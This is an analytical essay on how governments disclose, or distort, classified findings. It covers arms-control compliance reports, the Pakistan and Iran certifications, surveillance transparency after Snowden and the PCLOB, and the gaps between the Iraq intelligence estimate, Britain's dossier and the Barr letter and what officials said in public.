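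The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) justifies all the changes as a way to meet the same goals with about half the resources. The NRC issued its new procedure for the exercises in June 2026 (NRC, 2026), so 2025 may be the last full year for which the public can see how often the attackers won.

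## Arms control reports and presidential certifications

The NRC reports each year on guards at American nuclear plants. The State Department has a harder job, because it reports on whether foreign governments are keeping their arms control promises, and much of its evidence comes from intelligence agencies. Congress has sometimes also required a certification, a statement signed by the President that a particular condition holds. A certification may be a single sentence with no evidence, so its value to the public depends on its wording and on what happens when a President won't sign.

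### The annual compliance report

A section of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the President to send the report to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it and needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, but only has to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the President misses the deadline, the intelligence director must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June, so a White House can't avoid the subject just by being late.

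The main report must be unclassified, with classified annexes where necessary. Officials must put as many compliance questions as practicable in the unclassified part, but the intelligence agencies' detailed analysis can be left to the annexes. Once the State Department has raised a significant issue, it must keep discussing it every year until the issue is resolved and Congress has been told how. The board that monitored Huawei had no such duty, and in 2021 it stopped rating its confidence and did not explain why. American officials could still move an awkward issue into an annex, where the public could not see it.

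The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers events in 2024. A bureau responsible for arms control drafted it, relying on facts from the intelligence agencies. The department has since reorganised its arms control offices, as DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge of them, told the Senate. The report uses graded wording for its findings and defines each grade at the start.

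| What the United States has concluded | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The state broke its promise | Violation, or non-compliance | Non-adherence |
| The state may have broken it, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

North Korea is violating its nuclear inspection obligations. The department wrote that the evidence did not support a finding of a violation by Burma in 2024, but that it remained concerned about the country's lack of openness about past nuclear work. The drafters leave out findings that are only about what a country might do in future.

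These definitions help readers tell a conclusion from a suspicion without knowing the secret evidence, but they don't show how strong that evidence is. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence for its accusations. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, noted that this edition first appeared as an executive summary. It came out while the Trump administration was leaving several arms control agreements, which gave the administration a motive to stress other countries' violations, even if all of them were real.

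The department's finding about its own government deserves the least trust. It found that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024, and wrote that when other countries raised legitimate concerns, officials reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". A review meant to confirm compliance is unlikely to find a violation.

### Silence in the public edition

The State Department warned that some findings and concerns may appear only in its SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes, so a country's absence from the public text does not mean the department found no problems.

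In February 2026 two senior American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. They said it had tried to hide the test by decoupling, according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. One of the officials, Christopher Yeaw, gave what he called newly declassified details, the Associated Press reported in *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The April 2025 compliance report, the latest at the time, had not mentioned the alleged test. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted the omission and said it was unclear when officials had reached their conclusion.

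The agencies may have become confident only after April 2025, or the accusation may already have been in an annex, and the public had no way to tell which. But the officials made their accusation easier to check than most by saying that a station in the international network for detecting nuclear tests had picked up the signal. Foreign scientists can study that station's record without seeing any American intelligence.

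### How the accusations have held up

American compliance reports go back to 1984, so later events have tested some of the early ones. One accusation was that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which reviews the reports up to 2020, quotes the American message to Moscow that no new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons would be possible until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

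The United States had also concluded that an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a Soviet biological weapons facility, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin accepted that the military was responsible. In the early 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, but scientists later found that many of the samples were bee droppings.

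The reports have been right about some very secret programmes, but readers could not tell which accusations were sound from how firmly the reports stated them or whether the Soviets denied them.

### The missile without a name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In its July 2014 compliance report, the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by possessing, producing or testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range in that band. The finding, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, used the strongest grade of wording, but officials did not name the missile.

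Russia denied the accusation and complained that the United States had not told it which missile was meant. But by 2017 the annual reports listed the kinds of information that the United States had privately given Russia, including the names of companies that made the missile and the coordinates of test flights. If that is accurate, Russia had a good deal of information that the public and outside experts lacked. Officials may have had sound reasons to withhold the coordinates from the public, since other countries could use them to learn what American sensors can detect. They had a weaker case for withholding the missile's name, since Russia had chosen it.

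In late 2017 an American official publicly identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile existed but insisted its range was below 500 kilometres. The dispute moved from the missile's existence to its range, which outsiders could at least discuss.

The Americans had also been sharing intelligence with their allies, who became more certain in stages. At their summit in July 2018 NATO's members said that, without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December their foreign ministers dropped that qualification and announced that allies "have concluded" that Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729 in violation of the treaty. They also supported the American finding of a "material breach", meaning a violation serious enough to entitle the other side to suspend its own obligations.

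The missile's name was already public in July, so naming it can't explain the change by itself. In October President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and on 30 November Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly explained how Russia had disguised the missile's purpose. Russia had first tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either set of tests could look legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

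Coats's explanation is the step most likely to have persuaded sceptical outsiders, because they could compare the mechanism it described with the treaty's text. It disclosed the pattern of the tests but not how the Americans had observed them. The allied governments needed the public explanation less because they also had private intelligence, which NATO's statements don't describe.

Politics probably influenced the allies too. Germany and others wanted to give diplomacy a last chance before the Americans withdrew, and the ministers agreed to the declaration in return, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply, according to Shephard Media's *US gives Russia 60 days to comply with nuclear treaty*. CNAS's *Trump and NATO Show Rare Unity in Confronting Russia's Arms Treaty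 Violation* suggested that some ministers may have backed the finding because they hoped to save the treaty. NATO's endorsement is therefore good evidence that no ally found the intelligence absurd, but weaker evidence that all 29 members had independently reached the same conclusion.

In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile container and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, but the display couldn't show how far the missile could fly. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) repeated the accusation on 1 February, and the United States left the treaty that August. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not neutral, but if the measurement is right, the American finding of 2014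 was correct.

### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

A compliance report can describe doubt. The certifications that Congress demanded about Pakistan gave the President only two choices, to sign or not.

In the 1980s, Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army while secretly working on a nuclear weapon. Under the Pressler amendment, which Congress passed in August 1985, Pakistan could receive American military equipment and aid only if the President certified each year that it did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would acquire one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes these conditions as "one factual and one judgemental" and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid.

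The wording supports that view. A country can design a bomb, enrich uranium for it and buy the parts without possessing a finished device.

Declassified records show that American officials knew Pakistan was doing much of this:

- In July 1982 an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about its efforts to obtain weapon components, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.
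- A State Department memo of June 1983 described an active weapons project. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the memo after its release.
- In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior American diplomat, told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%, a level suitable for bombs. Zia had promised President Reagan to stay below 5%, which is enough for power stations. He laughed off the charge and said that the Americans "will have to accept my word".

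The last exchange comes from the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), which collects records about a Pakistani who had tried to buy special steel in the United States for enrichment equipment and to bribe a customs official for the export licence. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid over the case under a different law. The State Department disagreed because it feared that a cutoff would weaken Reagan in talks with the Soviets about Afghanistan, and the aid continued.

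Reagan kept certifying, including in October 1986, when intelligence reports described dramatic progress towards a weapon, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a press article preserved in CIA files. A spokesman said that the administration still had "serious concerns" and that nobody should read the certification as approval of Pakistan's programme. In November 1987 the Secretary of State, George Shultz, recommended that Reagan certify again, according to *Certification on Pakistan*, Adelman's (1987) message to the President.

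President George H. W. Bush signed the last certification on 5 October 1989. In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989), he repeated both statutory conditions in one sentence, gave no reasons, and ordered the memorandum published in the Federal Register. American officials later acknowledged that they had known Pakistan had probably crossed some of the limits set by earlier administrations.

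The certifications' factual claim, that Pakistan did not have a nuclear weapon, may have been literally true, since the records from 1982 to 1987 describe a weapons programme and not a finished weapon. The judgement that American aid was significantly reducing the risk is harder to defend, because the programme advanced so far while the aid flowed. Supporters of aid could reply that Pakistan would have moved faster without it. Nobody could prove them wrong, so this half of the certification was easy to sign and nearly worthless to the public.

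### The year the President did not sign

In October 1990 Bush did not certify. Pakistan mattered less to American strategy after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Bush had certified once since the withdrawal.

As a result, the United States could no longer deliver 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered, and Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that they were still undelivered, according to the Congressional Record (1995). But the administration continued to allow Pakistan to buy arms directly from American companies. Peter Galbraith, on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called this "a direct violation of both the spirit and letter of the law" in the Los Angeles Times (1992). Even a strict statute leaves the executive branch room to interpret what a refusal to certify requires.

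The condition was still specific enough to negotiate over. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British file on a later meeting in Islamabad. Pakistani officials told the American envoy, Bartholomew, that they had met two American conditions on highly enriched uranium. They said domestic politics prevented them from meeting the third, which was to destroy their nuclear cores and other bomb components. Bartholomew replied that the President could not possibly sign while Pakistan kept the cores. The American government was now treating the components of a bomb as a bomb, which it had not clearly done in the 1980s.

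Congress relaxed the restrictions in 1996. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so neither continuing the aid nor cutting it off had stopped the programme.

### A refusal while Iran complied

Congress used certification again in the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, shortly before Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Every 90 days the President had to certify that Iran was fully carrying out the deal, had corrected any serious breach, and had done nothing that could significantly advance a weapons programme. He also had to certify that the relief was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security.

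The Trump administration certified in April and July 2017, but on 13 October Trump announced he would not do so again. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear sites, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, and its head, Yukiya Amano, confirmed this the same day.

Trump's refusal was consistent with the inspectors' findings. He refused because he judged that Iran had done too little to deserve sanctions relief, and his Secretary of State, Rex Tillerson, had accepted that Iran was technically complying. But someone who heard only that the President had refused to certify Iran's compliance could easily have concluded that inspectors had caught Iran cheating.

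The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a faster procedure. Congress chose not to, and the United States stayed in the agreement until Trump withdrew in May 2018.

### What a signature can tell the public

An exact condition is useful only if it covers what people are worried about. If Congress had asked separately whether Pakistan was enriching uranium above 5%, making bomb components or possessing a device, the public would have had a warning years before the answer to the last question changed. A certification that no foreign government has a lab's model weights would have the same flaw as Pressler's wording, because it could be true until the day of the theft.

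Certifying several conditions with one signature also hides information. If Trump had been required to answer each condition of the Iran certification separately, the public would have seen him confirm the factual ones and refuse the political one. The compliance report handles this better by grading violations and concerns separately.

Requiring a named person to sign makes someone answerable, but a President relies on advisers whose views the public doesn't hear. Adelman raised his objections over Pakistan in secret memos that came out decades later. The compliance report at least requires the intelligence director's agreement. Congress could require the same for a certification, or require the signer to disclose that a senior official had dissented.

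Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance whether a president would ever refuse to certify. From 1985 to 1989 presidents had strong reasons to sign, and a reader who saw only the signatures could not have known whether any evidence would have stopped them. The missing certification in 1990 showed that there was a limit, but not that officials had applied the same limit in earlier years.

Harsher consequences do not always make a President certify more honestly. In 1987, during the argument over the steel case, Representative James Leach of Iowa said that the law under discussion put the administration "so much on the spot that a national security waiver is virtually inevitable", in the National Security Archive's account, and suggested milder steps such as a partial cut in aid. A President who can respond to bad news only by abandoning an ally has a strong reason to read the condition narrowly.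 If refusing to certify has few consequences, as with Iran, the President can refuse in order to express a political opinion. In both cases, a partial penalty tied to a factual condition would probably have led to a more honest decision about whether to certify.

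## Surveillance transparency after Snowden

A presidential certification at least commits one person to exact words. Before June 2013, the American public's main assurances about domestic surveillance came from officials' answers to Congress, and the best-known answer was false.

From late 2001 the NSA collected telephone records of nearly every call that certain American phone companies handled, including the numbers, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection in secret, after hearing only the government's side.

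### The answer to Senator Wyden

At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden had sent the question in advance. Afterwards he asked Clapper's staff to correct the record, but they declined to do so publicly, according to *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014).

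On 5 June the Guardian revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper then gave three different explanations of his testimony. He first claimed to have meant that the NSA did not pore over Americans' emails, though he had not mentioned emails at the hearing. Two days later he said he had given the least untruthful answer he could to an unfair question. Finally he wrote to the committee's chair that his answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different programme, aimed at foreigners. His office released the letter on 2 July, as Roll Call's *Clapper apologizes for erroneous testimony to Congress* (2013) reported.

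Robert Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, blamed Wyden for asking, arguing that a refusal to answer would have revealed to enemies that the programme existed. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice replied that officials often put off such questions until the closed session. Turner's point is fair if officials refuse only when they have something to hide, but a refusal would reveal very little if they always refused to discuss collection programmes in public.

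Clapper could not have deceived the committee's members, who already knew the true answer. FAS's *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that the committee allowed the public to be deceived. The committee could have announced, without revealing any secret, that the hearing record contained errors and should not be relied on. It said nothing, so a committee's silence about an official statement is poor evidence that the statement is true.

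### What informed senators could say

Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, had been trying to warn the public since 2011. That September they told the Attorney General in a letter that the government was misleading people about its legal authority for surveillance, according to PolitiFact. The Justice Department replied in October that Congress had known in detail about the classified uses of Section 215 and had renewed the law anyway, the radio station KPCW reported.

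In March 2012 the senators wrote that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the surveillance court had interpreted Section 215. They also said that a top-secret operation based on this interpretation was less crucial than officials claimed, according to The Tech's *Senators issue warning about use of the Patriot Act* (2012). They were right, but they could not say what the operation was, so voters knew only that two senators and the administration disagreed about a secret operation.

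A month earlier, a Justice Department official had told a judge that disclosing anything about the programme could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, which is the legal test for Top Secret. After the leak, Clapper declassified the main court order and two reports to Congress because he judged that their release was in the public interest, according to beSpacific. The releases show that officials could describe the programme in some detail once they had a reason to, though they don't prove the earlier prediction wrong, since Snowden had already revealed the central secret.

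### Testing the claim about plots

After the leak, officials defended the surveillance with the intelligence agencies' list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a separate power, under which agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American communications companies. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved Section 215, so the total was weak evidence that phone records had stopped any plots.

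The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examined those 12 cases. The board is an independent agency within the executive branch. The President appoints its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. Its first full-time chairman, David Medine, had taken office days before the leak. Thirteen senators asked the board for an unclassified report.

The board had much better access to information about the programme than any journalist or voter. According to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), members received classified briefings, read secret court opinions and inspectors general's reports, and watched a demonstration of the programme at the NSA. The board let the intelligence agencies check its draft facts about the programme's effectiveness but did not show them its conclusions. The agencies also reviewed the report for classified material,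 and Medine told Congress that none of the resulting changes affected the board's analysis or recommendations.

The board sorted the 12 cases by what the phone records had contributed, putting some in more than one category.

| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
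| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identified an unknown terrorism suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The most famous case was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails from an unknown person in the United States to an al-Qaeda courier, and the FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi. The NSA later found a number for one of his accomplices in the phone records, but the FBI already knew about the man.

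The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him years earlier and closed the case. The board thought the FBI might well have found him again without the NSA's tip.

Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies who was calling it, without collecting everyone's records.

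The board reported in January 2014 that it had not found one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the programme and published their reasons, but supported ten of the board's twelve recommendations. A review group appointed by President Obama had already found that information from the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks".

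The board set a demanding test by asking whether investigators could have got the same result another way, and a tool can be useful without passing it. Someone who cares mainly about speed might value the programme more than the board did. But officials had claimed that the phone records stopped plots, and people who had read the secret files found no such case. The board's later report on Section 702 was much more favourable, so it is harder to dismiss the first report as the work of people who opposed all surveillance.

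### Releasing the surveillance court's opinions

The government promised in 2009 to set up a process for releasing the surveillance court's significant opinions. Two and a half years later, Wyden and Udall wrote that the process had produced "literally zero results", according to *Secret Law*, a page on Wyden's Senate website.

Releases of court documents soon followed the leak. In August 2013 Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first opinion explaining why the court allowed the bulk collection of phone records, more than seven years after it had first approved the programme. In January 2014 the Director of National Intelligence authorised the release of many older orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The PCLOB encouraged judges to write with publication in mind, separating sensitive facts from legal reasoning.

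The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection of phone records. It also requires the intelligence director to review each surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. If the director withholds an opinion to protect national security, the government must publish a summary of the interpretation instead. The executive branch still decides what is safe to release.

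A ruling from March 2026 has tested that duty. The court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to filters that analysts used to find Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Under the administration's own guidance, officials review such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, complained that the ruling was still secret. They asked why anyone should trust the administration to obey the other limits on Section 702 if it would not follow this "simple statutory directive".

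The public had learned of the objection from press reports based on an undisclosed ruling, much as it learned about Section 215 in 2013.

### What the yearly statistics leave out

The intelligence director's office also publishes a yearly report with figures on surveillance orders, targets and searches for information about Americans. These figures show whether surveillance is growing without revealing who the targets are. Their value depends on how officials define what they count.

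FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in 2026 that the bureau's Section 702 searches were "over 99 percent compliant" with the rules, and attributed the figure to the surveillance court. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article critical of the programme, points out that agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches, which allowed them to leave those searches out of both the audits and the yearly count.

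Patel's percentage may be correct for the searches the FBI logged. Without the ruling, nobody outside government can tell whether the missing searches were a handful or a large share of the total. Any published pass rate for an AI lab's security controls could have the same problem if the lab decides which events count as tests.

### How numerical bands work

Companies that receive surveillance orders have their own reasons to publish numbers, including foreign customers' distrust of American technology after 2013. Under an early 2014 agreement between the government and companies, and later the USA FREEDOM Act, they can report only ranges, called bands, rather than exact figures.

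Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can't Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) describes a reporting band of 0 to 499 for national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records.

| Letters received in six months | Published figure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–499 |
| 20 | 0–499 |
| 498 | 0–499 |
| 501 | 500–999 |

The bands conceal most about companies that receive few orders. A company whose letters rose from 20 to 498 would report the same band both times, but a rise from 498 to 501 would move it into the next band and look like a jump. Because the lowest band starts at zero, a company that received no letters could not say so. A company that received 20,300 letters would report 20,000 to 20,499, which is accurate to within about 2.5%.

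The argument for concealing how many national security orders each company receives is that a spy or terrorist could look for the service that the government watches least. In 2015, Congress gave companies a choice of bands for reporting these numbers. The narrowest bands are 100 wide, but a company that uses them must combine all its national security orders into one yearly total.

### Twitter's lawsuit

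In 2014 Twitter asked the FBI to approve a report on the orders Twitter had received between July and December 2013. The FBI decided the totals were classified and blacked them out. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FBI would not even let Twitter use narrow bands such as 1–99, which would have confirmed that there was at least one order. Twitter sued, claiming the restriction violated its right to free speech.

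The Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) on 6 March 2023. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a speech restriction to pass, because the government was censoring particular content. They accepted that Twitter had a free-speech interest in discussing the subject. But after reading classified evidence, they found that the government had a "compelling" interest in secrecy and ruled in its favor (Tillman and Strohm, 2023). The civil liberties groups ACLU and EFF called the opinion dangerous and asked the full court to rehear the case. The Supreme Court declined to take it in January 2024.

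The judges checked the government's argument, but the figures were more than nine years old by the time of the ruling, and the public could not see why they were still sensitive. An AI company that wanted to publish a number from a classified security test might face the same obstacle, and could not count on a court to overrule the classification.

### The board after the dismissals

The PCLOB's work on phone records depended on members who could contradict the intelligence agencies without losing their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. According to James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, Trump dismissed two of them without cause.

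Those two sued. In November 2026 their lawyer argued before a federal appeals court in Washington that Congress had deliberately made the board independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

The Supreme Court has made the PCLOB members' case harder. In June it ruled that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, because Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies that wield significant executive power. In October it declined to hear a similar case from a former member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). The PCLOB has a better claim to independence than either agency, since it investigates and advises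 but cannot make rules or punish anyone. But its members still have to persuade the judges that Congress restricted their removal at all.

### Whether trust returned

More than a decade of releases has not settled the argument over Section 702. On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension failed "in bipartisan fashion". The law lapsed on 12 June.

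Votes are an imperfect measure of trust. The House bill also banned a Federal Reserve digital currency, so some senators may have opposed it for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

In November a coalition of critics that included the ACLU and the Brennan Center wrote that Americans "have good reason to distrust" unchecked surveillance by the executive branch. In the letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they allege that officials used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages.

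Supporters of Section 702 point to its value and to recent safeguards. The government says more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The House bill would have required the intelligence director's office to conduct monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American's information, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules.

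Published reports have let critics cite documented abuses, and have let supporters cite compliance rates and the PCLOB's favourable 2014 report on Section 702. Transparency has made the debate better informed, but there is little sign that it has made critics more willing to take officials at their word.

Collection continues because the court's March 2026 approval is valid for a year. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He has still joined the Attorney General and the CIA director in asking Congress to renew the law before January, when a Democratic majority would probably demand stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

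Some supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. The question was unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's approval expires on 17 March 2027. If the March 2026 ruling is still secret when Congress votes, members will be able to read the court's objections but voters won't, as happened when Congress renewed Section 215 before the leak.

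## Public summaries that departed from the classified findings

The public can't yet compare the surveillance court's 2026 ruling with what officials have told Congress about it. In some older cases, the government later released much of the secret document, so anyone can compare it with the earlier public summary.

### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

In September 2002, as President George W. Bush sought authority to invade Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the combined view of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies finished the classified estimate on 1 October. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Within a week, both houses of Congress voted to authorise war.

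The government released the estimate's key judgements in July 2003, four months after the invasion. They match the white paper closely in places, so the differences are easy to see.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, "although we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
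| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium; the Energy Department thought they probably were not | "Most intelligence specialists" thought so, but "some" did not |
| Nuclear weapons | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to get them | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert agent | The same list, plus "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
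| Small drones | Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance | No mention of the Air Force's view |

In the estimate, the words "we judge" marked a conclusion that analysts had drawn from incomplete evidence. Without those words, the conclusion reads as an observed fact.

The white paper's sentence about "all intelligence experts" is harder to call false, because the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the necessary skills and equipment. But hardly any readers would have guessed that the bureau doubted there was a serious programme.

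The white paper also left out the intelligence agencies' judgement that Iraq was, for the time being, "drawing a line short of conducting terrorist attacks" on the United States. This judgement weakened the case for war. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, pressed for its release, and the CIA declassified it in a letter to him on 7 October, in time for the vote.

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). It concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. It also criticised the white paper for not naming the dissenting agencies, which were the recognised experts on both the tubes and the drones. The white paper mentioned only "some" specialists, although the dissenters included the Energy Department,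 which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The committee also found the white paper's reference to the homeland inconsistent with the classified text.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report most seriously criticised the classified estimate itself, finding that most of its key judgements overstated the intelligence behind them or had no support in it. The sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" was in both the estimate and the public white paper, and American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A faithful summary would therefore still have misled the public, but it would have shown readers where the experts disagreed, and the dissenters turned out to be right about the aluminium tubes and the drones.

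### Britain's dossier

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text. In a foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Six months earlier, the JIC had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy".

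The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report probably concerned short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier didn't say so, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could hit British bases in Cyprus.

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review that reported in July 2004. He found that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence, but not beyond them, and that the dossier had not made the JIC's warnings about thin evidence clear. He also concluded that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to.

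Britain's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons also left out a dissent. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on chemical and biological weapons, objected in writing before publication that the draft was too certain about chemical production. Officials assured him that another report supported the wording, but it was too secret for his team to see, so the people best able to find a mistake in it could not check it. MI6 withdrew that report as unreliable in 2003.

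### The letter about the Mueller report

The Mueller report was confidential mainly because it contained grand jury evidence and details of continuing cases, but it raises the same problem. Robert Mueller, a special counsel, had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and whether President Trump had obstructed the inquiry. He delivered his report to Attorney General William Barr on 22 March 2019. Two days later Barr sent Congress a four-page letter setting out the report's "principal conclusions".

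Barr quoted Mueller's finding that the investigation "did not establish" that Trump's campaign had conspired with the Russian government, but he left out the first half of the sentence, which said that Russia worked to help Trump win and that the campaign expected to benefit from material Russia had stolen. On obstruction, Barr did report that Mueller had not exonerated the President, but added that he and his deputy considered the evidence insufficient for a charge.

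Mueller wrote to Barr on 27 March that the letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of his team's work. His staff had already written summaries intended for release, and he asked Barr to publish them. Barr preferred to wait for the whole report, which came out with redactions on 18 April. The public had only Barr's version for almost four weeks. Barr told Congress that he had never meant to summarise the full report, and that Mueller had not called the letter inaccurate.

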